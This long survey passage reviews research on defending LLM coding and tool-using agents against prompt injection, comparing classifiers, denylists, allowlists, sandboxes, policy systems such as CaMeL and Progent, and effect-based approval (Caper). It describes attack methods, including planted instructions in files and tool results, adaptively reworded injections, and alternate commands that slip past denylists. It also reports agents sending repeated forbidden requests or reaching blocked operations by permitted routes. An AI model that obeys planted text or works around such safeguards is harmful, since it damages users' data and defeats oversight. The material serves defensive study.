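A static test uses attacks that researchers choose before they see how the defended agent responds. In an adaptive test, the attacker observes the results and revises the attack. Ma and colleagues automated this process with a language model that proposed new attacks over six rounds. It learned only how often each one succeeded and did not know which defence the agent used. Against an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, the results were:

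| Defence | How it works | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Classifies tool results | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Classifies tool results | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Rewrites tool results to remove injections | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Checks actions against a plan and removes suspect text | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard blocked every static attack, but many of the rewritten attacks no longer resembled the instructions it could recognise. Open-ended tasks were again more vulnerable, with adaptive attacks succeeding against PIGuard 54.2% of the time, compared with 17.3% on fully specified tasks. When a user asks an agent to do whatever a document requires, a harmful item can look like any other entry in it.

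Some good scores against static attacks are due more to the model than to the defence. The standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence. Defences with good scores can also make an agent less useful. PIGuard and ProtectAI reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by a quarter to a half on every model.

Other studies also found that defences did worse against adaptive attacks than in static tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist instructions in tool results, succeeded 2% of the time on a static benchmark, but that the model had essentially no protection against adaptive attackers. He et al. tested several defences on a small Qwen model and averaged the success rates of the most successful attack against each. The average rose from 21.7% in static tests to 41.8% in adaptive ones.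 That rise probably overstates the effect of adaptation, because the static tests used 420 cases while the adaptive tests used 40 chosen for their vulnerability.

An adaptive test can be too weak to show that a defence is robust. *RAISED* (2026) tested the defence of the same name with an automated attacker, but the attacker never received a useful signal about which attempts were closer to succeeding. The paper therefore does not count the attacker's failure as evidence of robustness, and it limits its claims to static attacks.

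He and colleagues argue that most defences fail because they judge text the attacker controls. An attacker can reword an injection indefinitely but cannot change the user's task, so the researchers trained a model to reason at each step about whether its next action follows from that task. Six adaptive attacks succeeded against it 2.92% of the time on average with one base model and 3.75% with another. This approach should work well against a request for an unrelated payment, but it may help less with the inflated refund, because paying a refund follows from the user's task.

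### What secrecy can and cannot protect

Outsiders who know how an agent ranks its sources can predict which ones will influence it most. They can also predict which actions nobody will check if they know which tools run without review. Some of this information is public, including the tiers of review in Claude Code's auto mode.

Keeping such details private can slow an attacker down. Participants in the competition were given information that a real attacker would have to find out, such as the exact tool call to aim for. But Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacker knew only the general types of defence in the published literature, and could improve just by observing which attacks succeeded. An attacker may not need access to the model it targets, either. Korgul and colleagues found that attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on each of the other five models 82.5% of the time on average.

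Cryptographers have long assumed that an opponent knows how a system works and that only its keys are secret. In their threat model, He et al. also assume that the attacker knows every technical detail of the defence except secret credentials. A company can replace a stolen key quickly, but it can't easily redesign an agent whenever someone learns its rules. Under this standard, a tool should skip review only if its misuse would do little harm, however unlikely outsiders are to learn of the exemption.

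### Where checks belong

Defenders can use the same knowledge to decide what to protect. If an agent gives skill files the most weight, the company should tightly control who can edit them. Wei and colleagues also found that Sonnet 4.6 inspected a new script closely but ran a familiar one without checking whether it had changed. A harness can check for changes automatically. Open-ended requests need more checks than precise ones.

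In *Mind the Web*, Shapira and colleagues propose a separate judge model that receives only the user's task and the agent's proposed action. Text planted on a web page cannot reach the judge directly, and the judge could still stop an agent that leaves a travel site for an unrelated one. However, it could not check the refund, because neither the task nor the proposed payment contains the order record. It would also miss a false summary, which can mislead the user without any suspicious action.

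Zhang and colleagues suggest checking each important value in a tool call against the source authorised to set it. In the refund case, the payment tool would accept an amount only from the order record, however persuasive the buyer's evidence was. Even a buyer who knew about the check would have to alter the order record to get a larger refund. A defence called CaMeL already tracks where values come from. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it reduced attack success to 1.3%, but the agents completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks, compared with 95.3% without a defence. A check limited to a few consequential values, such as refund amounts and bank details, might interfere less, though they did not test one.

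## Experiments that restrict commands, tools and network access

A harness can block an action without checking whether it is harmful, for example by disabling all network connections. Zhu and colleagues measured the effects of such restrictions by switching nine safeguards on and off in coding agents.

The HarnessSecurity-Bench benchmark contains 23 tasks, two to four for each safeguard. The tasks ran in six harnesses (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot), all using the same base model, GLM-5.2. Each combination of task, harness and setting ran ten times, for a total of 2,500 trials. Within each comparison, only the safeguard under test changed.

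The user's request is always legitimate, and the agent can complete it without doing harm. Zhu and colleagues planted text in documentation, code comments, tool descriptions and database records that presents a harmful action as a normal part of the job. In one task, maintenance notes describe emptying a job queue as a necessary step in repairing a scheduler. After each run, programs inspect the files, databases and server records to score the requested work and the harmful effects separately.

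| Safeguard | Attack success, off | Attack success, on | Useful work, off | Useful work, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command allowlist | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| Command denylist | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Prompt-injection filter | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.0% | 83.1% |
| Limits on external tools | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Limits on file locations | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
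| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| Marking a project as untrusted | 75.3% | 40.3% | 100.0% | 80.0% |
| Review of permission requests | 95.6% | 29.2% | 95.4% | 77.1% |

Each row includes only the harnesses that allowed both settings: one for the injection filter, four for denylists and file locations, five for untrusted projects and six for the rest. The table can't be used to rank the safeguards, because each was tested on its own tasks and attacks.

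In the last row, "off" means that the harness approved actions automatically, and "on" means that a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, reviewed the agent's permission requests. The effect of review varied greatly between harnesses. In Gemini CLI, review cut attack success from 100% to 3.3% and reduced useful work by only about two percentage points. In Qwen Code, review stopped every attack but cut useful work from 94.6% to 50.0%. In Codex, 81.7% of the attack effects still occurred with review on.

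### When useful and harmful work need the same access

Network isolation stopped nearly every attack but caused one of the largest losses of useful work. In one task, the agent had to repair a project's list of dependencies, which required downloading packages. Installing them triggered a hidden script that sent data to the attacker. With isolation on, Claude Code could not reach the package server, so neither the installation nor the theft took place. Attack success on this task fell from 100% to zero, and useful work fell from 96% to 76%.

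Across all six harnesses, agents passed 162 fewer checks of useful work with isolation on, and 161 of those checks required a network connection. On checks of local code, agents passed 437 out of 480 without isolation and 436 with it. Isolation should therefore have little effect on work that needs no network. For other work, a narrower rule could in principle allow the package server and refuse all other addresses.

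Read-only mode reduced useful work by a similar amount, mainly because agents could not save changes. Of the 367 checks of useful work that agents no longer passed, 347 required them to do so.

Limits on external tools worked well only when the harmful action required a tool that the task did not need. In two of the three tasks, the agent read planted instructions to make a privileged call, such as updating a protected registry. The limits cut attack success from 78% to 17% in one of these tasks and from 88% to zero in the other. In the third task, false business records led the agent to delete evidence and change user privileges through a database it also needed for the task, and attack success fell only from 82% to 77%.

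The same setting can also work differently across harnesses. Limits on file locations stopped every attack in Codex and gptme but had no effect in Claude Code, where 97.5% of the attack effects occurred with or without them. The planted text in these tasks led agents to run helper programs that wrote or deleted files outside the permitted folders. Codex enforces its limit with a sandbox, whereas a rule on the agent's own file tools might not restrict such programs, which could explain the difference.

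Allowlists reduced useful work only slightly, but attacks still succeeded at rates from 18.3% in Qwen Code to 95.0% in gptme. With an allowlist on, the average attack success rate across the six harnesses also varied by task, at 28% in one and 72% in the other. In some runs, the agent could still perform a blocked operation through a permitted program. In other runs, it completed the same task without that operation.

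Marking a project as untrusted makes a harness stop loading some of the project's instructions and settings. Gemini CLI refused to start in such projects, which caused all of the lost useful work. In the other four harnesses, agents still did all the useful work, while attack success fell from 75.8% to 50.4%.

### Why the injection filter changed so little

Only gptme allowed a paired test of its injection filter. The attackers achieved 16 of 60 possible effects with the filter off and 14 with it on. If the checks were independent, the data would be consistent with anything from a fall of about 19 percentage points in the attackers' success rate to a rise of about 12. A reduction like those from network isolation or denylists is therefore very unlikely in these tasks, though the result doesn't prove that the filter is useless.

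The filter searches tool results for explicit injection phrases and adds a warning when it finds one. The planted text mostly contained no such phrases. In one task, an incident-reporting service replied that it would issue a receipt only after receiving the original logs and attachments. A legitimate service could send the same reply. A network rule can stop the logs from leaving even if the agent follows the request, whereas this filter works only if it detects the text and the model then acts on the warning.

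The other five harnesses were each tested in only one setting, so their results can't isolate the effect of a filter. Attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time against GitHub Copilot, which has no injection filter, and 30.0% of the time against Gemini CLI, whose filter is always on. The two harnesses differ in many other ways, so this difference is not evidence that the filter made Gemini CLI less safe.

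### Denylists against fixed attacks

Denylists cut attack success almost to zero and slightly improved useful work, partly because of a task in which planted text told the agent to copy a secret signing key as part of a validation step. The key then appeared in the agent's report, which made the report invalid. When the denylist blocked the copying, the agent delivered a usable report without the key.

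The whole fall in attack success came from the task with the signing key, where it dropped from 83% to 2.5% in the four paired harnesses. In the other denylist task, the agent's job was to remove duplicate records, and no attack worked in any harness, with or without a denylist.

Codex and gptme have built-in denylists that users cannot switch off. Attacks on the same task still succeeded 20% of the time in Codex and 80% of the time in gptme, and the gptme rate was about as high as in the harnesses running no denylist. A denylist helps only if its rules cover the operation the attacker wants, and the rules in gptme's list apparently did not.

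### How many denylists leave another command open

Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, asked whether denylists in real projects cover the operations they seem intended to block. They collected 1,709 denylists with a total of 13,332 rules for Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode from public code repositories.

Their method depends on a distinction between commands and operations. A command is a program with its arguments, while an operation is a change or result that the command produces, such as displaying a file or deleting it. Several commands can perform the same operation. A list fully blocks an operation if it blocks every command on the machine that can perform it, and partly blocks the operation if it blocks at least one but leaves another open. For each operation *o*, Chen and Lin calculated:

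fragility(*o*) = lists that partly block *o* ÷ (lists that partly block *o* + lists that fully block *o*)

The calculation leaves out lists that do not block *o*, since whoever wrote them may never have wanted to block it. One list blocks six common commands for displaying files of secret settings, but other standard programs can display the same files, so it counts as fragile for reading files.

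To find such gaps, Chen and Lin had a language model read the documentation for each program on a standard Linux system and propose ways to perform seven file operations. They ran each proposal in a sandbox and checked the result. To test whether a command could read a file, for instance, they put a unique marker in the file and looked for it in the output. If a proposal failed, the model received the error message and could try again up to five times. The gaps they report are therefore real, but the model may have missed others.

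Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the operation. More popular projects had somewhat better lists for some operations, but at least 44.4% of the lists were fragile in every group of projects for every operation.

Two explanations for the omissions had statistical support. First, for every operation except deletion, lists were more likely to omit less widely used programs, probably because the people writing the lists did not know of them or did not think of them. Second, programs with several uses were missing from a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for programs with one use. Chen and Lin suggest that list writers leave out such programs on purpose to keep their harmless uses available. The omitted programs' basic documentation usually mentioned the relevant operation, although Chen and Lin had expected these programs to be ones with hidden abilities.

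To block all reading of the protected files, an author would have to add an average of 217 missing programs to the list. Blocking deletion would require adding 54, and blocking changes to a file's permissions only 3. Many of these programs also have harmless uses, so a complete list could interfere with ordinary work.

### Why the two denylist results are compatible

Zhu and colleagues tested whether a fixed attack succeeded, while Chen and Lin tested whether another command existed. An attack can get past a denylist with a different command only if a suitable one is available and the agent uses it after the harness refuses the first. Chen and Lin's results show that a suitable command is usually available. If the lists in HarnessSecurity-Bench had similar gaps, GLM-5.2 seldom looked for another command in the task with the signing key.

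The low attack success rate therefore depends on the model's behaviour and the wording of the attack as well as on the list. In the allowlist tasks, the same model sometimes carried out a refused operation by a permitted route. A more persistent model might do so more often, and an attacker could rewrite the planted text to include a command that the list omits.

Chen and Lin assume a powerful attacker who has read the denylist and can determine which commands the agent proposes. The first assumption is realistic for many open-source projects, which publish their lists with their code. Chen and Lin conclude that a list with a gap "provides no effective protection", which is reasonable under those assumptions but too strong otherwise. An honest agent that makes a mistake will often use a common command, which most lists include. Deletion may be an exception, since Chen and Lin found no relation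 between a deletion program's popularity and its omission from denylists.

The measure may also exaggerate how often the lists' authors failed to block what they intended. It counts a list that forbids one especially destructive form of a command as partly blocking deletion in general, though the list's author may have wanted to stop only that form.

### Which harnesses have these safeguards

Zhu and colleagues also examined the documentation and, where available, the source code of 40 coding-agent harnesses. Three language models and two researchers independently rated whether each harness had a safeguard and whether it was on by default. Adding up their ratings gives the following totals for four of the safeguards, with ranges where the raters disagreed:

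| Safeguard | Harnesses that have it | On by default |
|---|---|---|
| Command denylist | 24 | 14 |
| Command allowlist | 17 or 18 | 1 or 2 |
| Network isolation | 15 or 16 | 4 or 5 |
| Prompt-injection filter | 4 | 3 |

These are minimum numbers, because the raters often lacked the evidence to decide. For example, they could not determine whether any of the 13 closed-source products had an injection filter. Still, the totals suggest that a developer who installs a harness and keeps its default settings will often have a denylist but seldom an allowlist or network isolation. The loss of useful work may explain why so few companies turn on network isolation for everyone, but allowlists reduced useful work very little in the tests.

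### Written rules and an enforced gate

Many teams also put a rules file in a project for the agent to read before it starts work, but the file cannot stop the agent from breaking the rules. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared a one-page rules file with a gate, a simple program that blocked a fixed list of requests before they reached a simulated online service.

Three agents (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model) worked on tasks that could lead them to cross a boundary. In some tasks, the approved route to the service refused the agent's request, and the documentation described a forbidden route. In others, the agent encountered a destructive shortcut or planted text telling it to send its access token to another address. Dhuri switched off the agents' usual permission prompts to study the file and the gate without them.

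With the gate in place, agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 runs, three without the rules file and two with it. All five runs involved OpenCode, and the gate blocked every request. In one run, the agent sent seven forbidden requests in a row, so at least some agents persist after a refusal. In a third condition, with no gate and a neutral file about as long as the rules file, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. The service itself refused them in three of those runs.

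These numbers are strong evidence that the gate worked but provide little evidence about the rules file. Dhuri planned to run the agents without the gate, both with and without the rules file, but a script error kept the gate on in all of those runs. With so few attempts, the difference between three and two could easily be chance.

One result suggests that the rules file did have some influence. In all five runs of one task type with no file, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project. With the neutral file, it did so in four of five. The rules file told agents never to use a credential they had not been given. With that file, OpenCode tried to use a found token only once, and the gate blocked it, so no found token reached the service. This was one of many measurements on a single agent, so it needs to be repeated.

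The rules file also unexpectedly lowered one agent's score. One line required certain operations to use an idempotency key, a unique code that prevents the same request from taking effect twice. Another required agents to do exactly what the task specified. Codex added the key in places the task did not mention, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The scores of the other three agents in this part of the study, including Gemini CLI, changed by less than 2.5 percentage points. Dhuri considers Codex's interpretation defensible, so the file's ambiguity was part of the problem.

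The gate applied the same rules to every agent, but it could block only what Dhuri had listed in advance. A command denylist has the same weakness, but it matters less for the gate, because a service with a handful of routes can have a complete list, whereas a typical computer has hundreds of programs with overlapping abilities.

### Deciding on the actions before reading untrusted text

Some defences limit what planted text can influence, so they do not have to recognise it. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) base several designs on the principle that untrusted material an agent has read must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences.

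In a plan-then-execute design, the agent chooses its tool calls before it reads any outside data. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The assistant plans two calls, one to read the calendar and one to email the boss's address. Text that an attacker has planted in a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, but it can still change what the email says.

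In a dual-model design, a privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. If the privileged model needs an email address from a document, the quarantined model extracts it and ordinary software stores it under a label. The privileged model can then use the label to have the software send a message to the address without seeing the address. Text in the document therefore cannot give the privileged model instructions, although it can supply a false address.

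For simpler jobs, a developer can restrict the quarantined model's answer to a fixed form. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an agent that searches a folder for invoices and emails them to the accounts department. The quarantined model reads each file and returns only yes or no. Instructions in a malicious file can get that file included among the invoices, but they can't make the agent send other files or use a different address.

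These designs suit tasks in which the agent can choose its actions in advance. They are much harder to apply when someone asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list, because the agent must read the list to find out what to do. Debugging poses a similar problem because each step depends on the result of the last. So far, the designs also do not protect against malicious text that the user pastes into the request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and recommend building agents for narrower purposes.

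### How CaMeL and Progent restrict an agent

CaMeL, a defence published in 2025, implements the dual-model design as a computer program. A trusted model writes the program from the user's request, specifying which tools to call and how data should pass between them. A second model, which has no tools, processes any untrusted text, and the program treats its output only as data. CaMeL also tracks where each value came from. Before a tool call runs, CaMeL checks against a policy whether values from those sources may be used in that way. For instance, it could refuse to send a private document to an address that came from a stranger's email.

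Progent, also from 2025, leaves the ordinary agent loop in place. For each task, a language model turns the user's request into a policy, which is an allowlist. If the user asks to pay a bill, the policy might allow one payment to the supplier they named. Progent updates the policy as tools return results, so it can narrow a broad permission to a particular file or account once the agent has found the right one. Ordinary software enforces the policy on each tool call.

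In the tests described earlier, Progent stopped most standard attacks but made almost no difference when planted text corrupted the result of the user's own task. CaMeL stopped nearly all of those corruptions but prevented most ordinary work.

### Measuring the permission that a defence leaves open

An attack can fail because the defence blocked it or because the model never tried the harmful action. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by presenting tool calls directly to five defences, without needing an agent to propose them, and recording which calls the defences allowed.

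The calls came from AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, which cover office, banking, travel and chat work. For each task, Sharma and colleagues listed the calls in the benchmark's solution and generated others that the task did not need. Some of the unneeded calls used the wrong tool, some used the right tool with the wrong arguments, and some came from the benchmark's prompt injections. This gave 3,551 different calls, many of which they tested at several points in a task.

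Because some unneeded calls do much more damage than others, each one has a weight *w*:

- An extra read or draft that affects only the user has a weight of 1.
- A reversible action that affects someone else has a weight of 3.
- An irreversible action that affects only the user has a weight of 9.
- An irreversible action that affects money or another person has a weight of 27.

Sharma and colleagues then calculated:

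leakage = sum of *w* over unneeded calls allowed ÷ sum of *w* over all unneeded calls

Suppose a defence must allow or block one needless file read and one needless bank transfer. Its leakage is 1/28 (about 4%) if it allows only the read, and 27/28 (about 96%) if it allows only the transfer.

In one banking task, a user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the monthly rent payment. The correct call raises the payment to 1,200. Progent allowed this call but also allowed calls that set the rent to zero or one cent, so its policy did not restrict the payment to the correct amount. CaMeL refused the correct amount as well as the wrong ones, probably because the new rent came from a file that an outsider could have altered.

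The table gives the results for the five defences, with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the policy or judging the calls. It also includes an allowlist that permits every tool the task needs, with any arguments.

| Defence | Leakage | Needed calls allowed | Attacks allowed | Tasks completed without defence | Tasks completed with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96.1% | 25 of 609 | 85.6% | 74.2% |
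| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | 16 of 609 | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 34 of 609 | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | 46 of 609 | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 30.1% | Not measured | 74 of 581 | 92.4% | 89.0% |
| Allowlist of tool names | 35.5% | 100% | 99 of 609 | Not run | Not run |

Permission Assistant uses a model to predict whether the user would permit each call, and AC4A writes one access policy at the start of a task. An attack counts as allowed if the defence would let through every call it needs. This differs from the attack success rate because the agent might still ignore the planted text. Sharma and colleagues could not usefully measure the success rate because AgentDojo's standard attack no longer worked on their agent, even without a defence.

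The allowlist of tool names permits only the tools that the task needs, but it still leaves open more than a third of the weighted harm, so restricting tools by name alone is not enough. In the rent task, for example, the attacker redirects another regular payment with the same tool that adjusts the rent.

Leakage does not predict how much useful work a defence prevents. Progent and AC4A had almost the same leakage, but agents completed 87.6% of tasks with Progent and 50.5% with AC4A. CaMeL had low leakage partly because it refused so many calls. It refused 41% of the 1,432 calls that the agent was entitled to make for its tasks, compared with 23% for Progent and 9% for Permission Assistant.

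CaMeL nevertheless interfered with legitimate tasks far less here than in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The most likely reason is that the tasks in those tests depended on values in retrieved documents, such as the amount of an authorised refund, and CaMeL's policies often block actions that rely on such values. A company could therefore find CaMeL practical for one kind of work and unusable for another.

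Progent's updates made its permissions tighter. When Sharma and colleagues stopped Progent from updating its first policy, leakage rose from 10.3% to 16.0%, while the share of needed calls it allowed barely changed. But in 16 cases, the updates led Progent to allow a legitimate call at one point in a task and refuse it at another, although either order of work would have been acceptable.

Progent's results also depend on the model that writes the policy. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, leakage rose to 13.1% and the share of needed calls that Progent allowed fell to 85.9%. Progent shares this weakness with content filters, because a model must still interpret what the user wants. They differ in that Progent's model writes its first policy from the request, before the agent has read any untrusted text.

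Small differences in the table are not meaningful, because the confidence intervals of the first four defences overlap and repeated runs of the same defence gave different scores. The benchmark's checks confirmed only 27% of the labels, and the rest depend on the rules that Sharma and colleagues used to decide what each task needed. Auto mode leaked more than chance would explain, but Anthropic designed it for coding and these were mostly office tasks.

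Sharma and colleagues did much better with an ideal policy, which they built from the benchmark's answers and which specified the exact arguments for each call. Its leakage was 0.2%, and it allowed 91% of the needed calls. A real defence doesn't have these answers, so it must work out the right amount or recipient from the user's request and from files that an attacker may have changed.

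## Experiments comparing command text with observed effects

The filters and permission rules described so far decide whether to allow a command before it runs. Caper, the approval system in *Shall We Approve?*, first runs the command in a container, an isolated environment that it can restore to its earlier state, and then decides whether to keep the result. Wu, Chen and colleagues designed it for commands such as `make clean`, which can be safe in one project and destructive in another even when the text is the same. They compared Caper with six other systems on two benchmarks, with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent.

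### The two benchmarks

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, gave agents ordinary development requests in projects where an obvious way of doing the work causes harm. Wu and colleagues used the 682 tasks that need only shell commands, which cover three scenarios:

- In 275 tasks, a file, a setting or a tool's output contains malicious instructions.
- In 174 tasks, there is no attacker, but some ways of doing the job are dangerous. For example, an agent might get round a permission error by giving every user on the machine full access to the files.
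- In 233 tasks, something in the project shows that the request is unsafe there. Resetting a database is routine during development but can be disastrous if customers depend on it.

SABER's rules check the agent's commands and the resulting changes for eight categories of harm, including data destruction and information leaks. A language model then looks for harm that the rules missed. In Hu and colleagues' tests of 13 models, tasks without an attacker led to harm almost as often (68.3% of runs) as tasks with planted instructions (70.1%).

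Those rates are much higher than the ones Wu and colleagues report, partly because Hu and colleagues exclude runs in which the agent failed at the task without causing harm. Wu and colleagues also corrected SABER's scoring rules, which, for instance, had counted a search for the name of a file-transfer program as a use of the program. Under the original rules, harm rates are 1.0 to 3.2 percentage points higher, and Caper still has the lowest.

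Wu and colleagues built the second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, from 13 small projects used by Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a particular tool for a routine job, such as building the project. The tool does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file not mentioned in the request. The harmful code may be in a readable script, reached through a Makefile or a chain of scripts, or in a compiled program without its source code. Each dangerous task has a safe twin with the same request, files and command, except that the tool's code is harmless.

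### What the safe twins measure

Blocking 60% of commands at random would prevent a good deal of harm in the dangerous tasks, but it would also block 60% of the safe twins. An approver that detects the harm would block many dangerous commands and few twins.

An approver that reads only the request and the command receives the same input for a dangerous command and its safe twin, so it should block both equally often, apart from random variation. An approver that also reads the agent's history might do better if the agent has already opened the script.

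To check the labels, Wu and colleagues ran every tool and compared the files before and after. They also gave two language models the tools' full code and the resulting file changes. Both models classified all 204 tasks correctly in three attempts each. This confirms the labels, but it also means the right verdict is obvious to anyone who knows the effects, whereas real work includes more doubtful cases.

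### How Caper reaches a decision

For each shell command, Caper follows five steps:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container in which the agent is working.
2. It runs the command there with networking switched off, and records file operations, connection attempts and output. The agent does not receive the output yet.
3. It condenses the record into a short report of the command's effects.
4. A language model, the approver, reads the user's task, the agent's history, the command and the report. It then allows or blocks the command and gives a reason.
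5. If the approver allows the command, Caper keeps the changed container and passes the output to the agent. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent the reason, so that it can try something safer.

An allowed command runs only once, because Caper keeps the result of the trial.

The report lists lasting file changes, attempted connections, output shown to the user, and any reads of protected files, such as those containing passwords. For small text files, it includes the changed lines. The median report on SABER is 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the raw record.

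In one SABER task, the agent ran a project script that was supposed to check dependencies. The report showed that the script had read a credentials file and tried to contact three addresses, and the approver blocked it. Caper links a connection to earlier reads by the same process, which is good evidence of an attempted leak but does not prove what the script would have sent.

The approver takes a median of 3.2 seconds per decision. The container adds about half a second for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one. At that pace, a turn with 300 shell commands would take roughly 18 minutes longer. The average cost of a SABER task rises from $0.006 without approval to $0.019 with it.

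### A database migration

In another task, a user asks the agent to run a database migration (an update to the database's structure) with `make migrate`. The instructions this command runs also delete three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command, and the tables were lost.

With Caper, the agent read the Makefile and then proposed the same command. Caper ran it and reported that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The approver concluded that the command had destroyed data without a backup and blocked it. After Caper restored the database, the agent read the migration script, made a backup and ran the script directly. The migration succeeded and all the tables survived.

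The smaller file was indirect evidence of the deletion, because Caper shows changed lines only for small text files and could not list the missing tables. The file shrank because the command compacted the database after deleting the tables. Many databases keep the freed space until somebody compacts them, so without that step the report might have shown only that the file had changed. A legitimate migration can also shrink a database, and the approver would then have to decide whether the user wanted the deletion.

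### Harm with and without observed effects

The table gives the percentage of tasks that ended in harm on each benchmark. For YoloFS-Ext, it also gives how often each system blocked the harmful command and the matching command in the safe twin. TS-Guard is the guard model from Mou and colleagues.

| Approver | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Harmful command blocked | Safe twin blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
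| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6% | 62.7% | 14.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 62.7% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 84.3% | 1.0% |

On SABER, 14.8% to 18.8% of tasks ended in harm under the five systems that decide from text. Without approval, the 95% confidence interval for the harm rate is 16.6% to 23.1%, so TS-Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard may have made no difference. The choice of agent affected the harm rate more than any approver did. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the agent and no approval, 52.7% of tasks ended in harm.

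On YoloFS-Ext, the text-based systems blocked dangerous commands and their safe counterparts about equally often. CARE caught about three-quarters of dangerous commands in Liu and colleagues' main test, where the danger was usually visible in the command, but only 2% of the harmful commands on YoloFS-Ext. Harm was much more frequent with TS-Guard than with no approval. TS-Guard blocked 39% of all commands but seldom the harmful one, so it may have stopped the agent from inspecting the tools before running them.

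In the fairest comparison, Wu and colleagues replaced the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode with Caper and kept the same agent and approver model. On SABER, the change cut the harm rate by about a third, from 14.8% to 10.0%. On YoloFS-Ext, where the commands hide their effects, the rate fell much further, from 62.7% to 6.9%. Both approvers used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, so auto mode may perform differently in the actual product, which uses Anthropic's own model. Wu and colleagues also did not run Claude Code with approval switched off, so the table cannot show how much of auto mode's lower harm rate on SABER came from its classifier.

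Caper's low rate of false blocks on the twins may not carry over to SABER, which has no twins. On SABER, Caper blocked 23.7% of all commands and at least one command in 78.8% of tasks, although only 19.7% of tasks ended in harm without approval, so many of those blocks were probably unnecessary.

The agent safely completed fewer SABER tasks with Caper (48.6%) than without approval (57.4%). The share of tasks in which it safely declined or paused to ask the user rose from 9.1% to 19.1%. The share that ended with neither harm nor a safe outcome rose from about 14% to 25%, so Caper turned some harmful runs into failures and also prevented some useful work.

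### What the approver needs to know

Wu and colleagues then varied the information that Caper's approver received on YoloFS-Ext. "Dialogue" in the table means the user's request, the agent's history and the command.

| Information given to the approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
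| Dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Dialogue and observed effects, without changed lines | 13.7% | 2.9% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Without a report of effects, extra context made the approver more cautious but no better at recognising safe tools. When it read only the command, its verdict depended largely on the command's form. It blocked every safe twin that ran a script or compiled program directly, but only 3 of the 52 that used `make go`, although it could not have known from either kind of command that the tool was harmless.

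To predict a command's effects, a language model read the command and any files it referred to, up to three levels deep. Relying on these predictions prevented at least as much harm as observing the effects, but it blocked far more safe twins. Every compiled safe twin was blocked because the model could not read compiled programs. Even when the tool was a readable script, the approver blocked 46% of the safe twins, because predictions left it unsure where a trial run would have shown that nothing harmful had happened.

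Showing the approver the changed lines mattered mainly when a tool overwrote a file. Without them, harmful outcomes in these tasks rose from 3 to 10, because the approver could see only that the file's size had changed. The approver could still recognise deletions from the list of missing files.

Showing the approver only the command and its effects gave the best result, with one harmful outcome compared with eight when the approver also read the dialogue. The dialogue may have made some damage seem justified, though the numbers are small. Leaving out the dialogue suits YoloFS-Ext because its requests never include the hidden damage. In ordinary work, though, the approver needs to see the request to tell whether the user wanted a file deleted.

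An approver also needs good judgement to use observed effects well. When Wu and colleagues used a weaker model as the approver, showing it the observed effects cut its false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm was 33.3% with the effects shown and 25.5% without.

### Showing the agent its changes afterwards

YoloFS, the filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built, also uses observed effects but lets the agent judge them first. It holds the agent's changes in a staging area, outside the user's real files. After each command, the agent receives a summary of what changed and can return to an earlier snapshot. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and decides whether to keep them.

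In Zhong and colleagues' own test, Claude Code noticed and undid hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks. In the other three, it accepted the damage because the changes seemed to fit the request. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original. Claude Code noticed the deletion but treated it as a normal part of deployment. The user could still reject the change, because YoloFS had not yet applied it to the real files.

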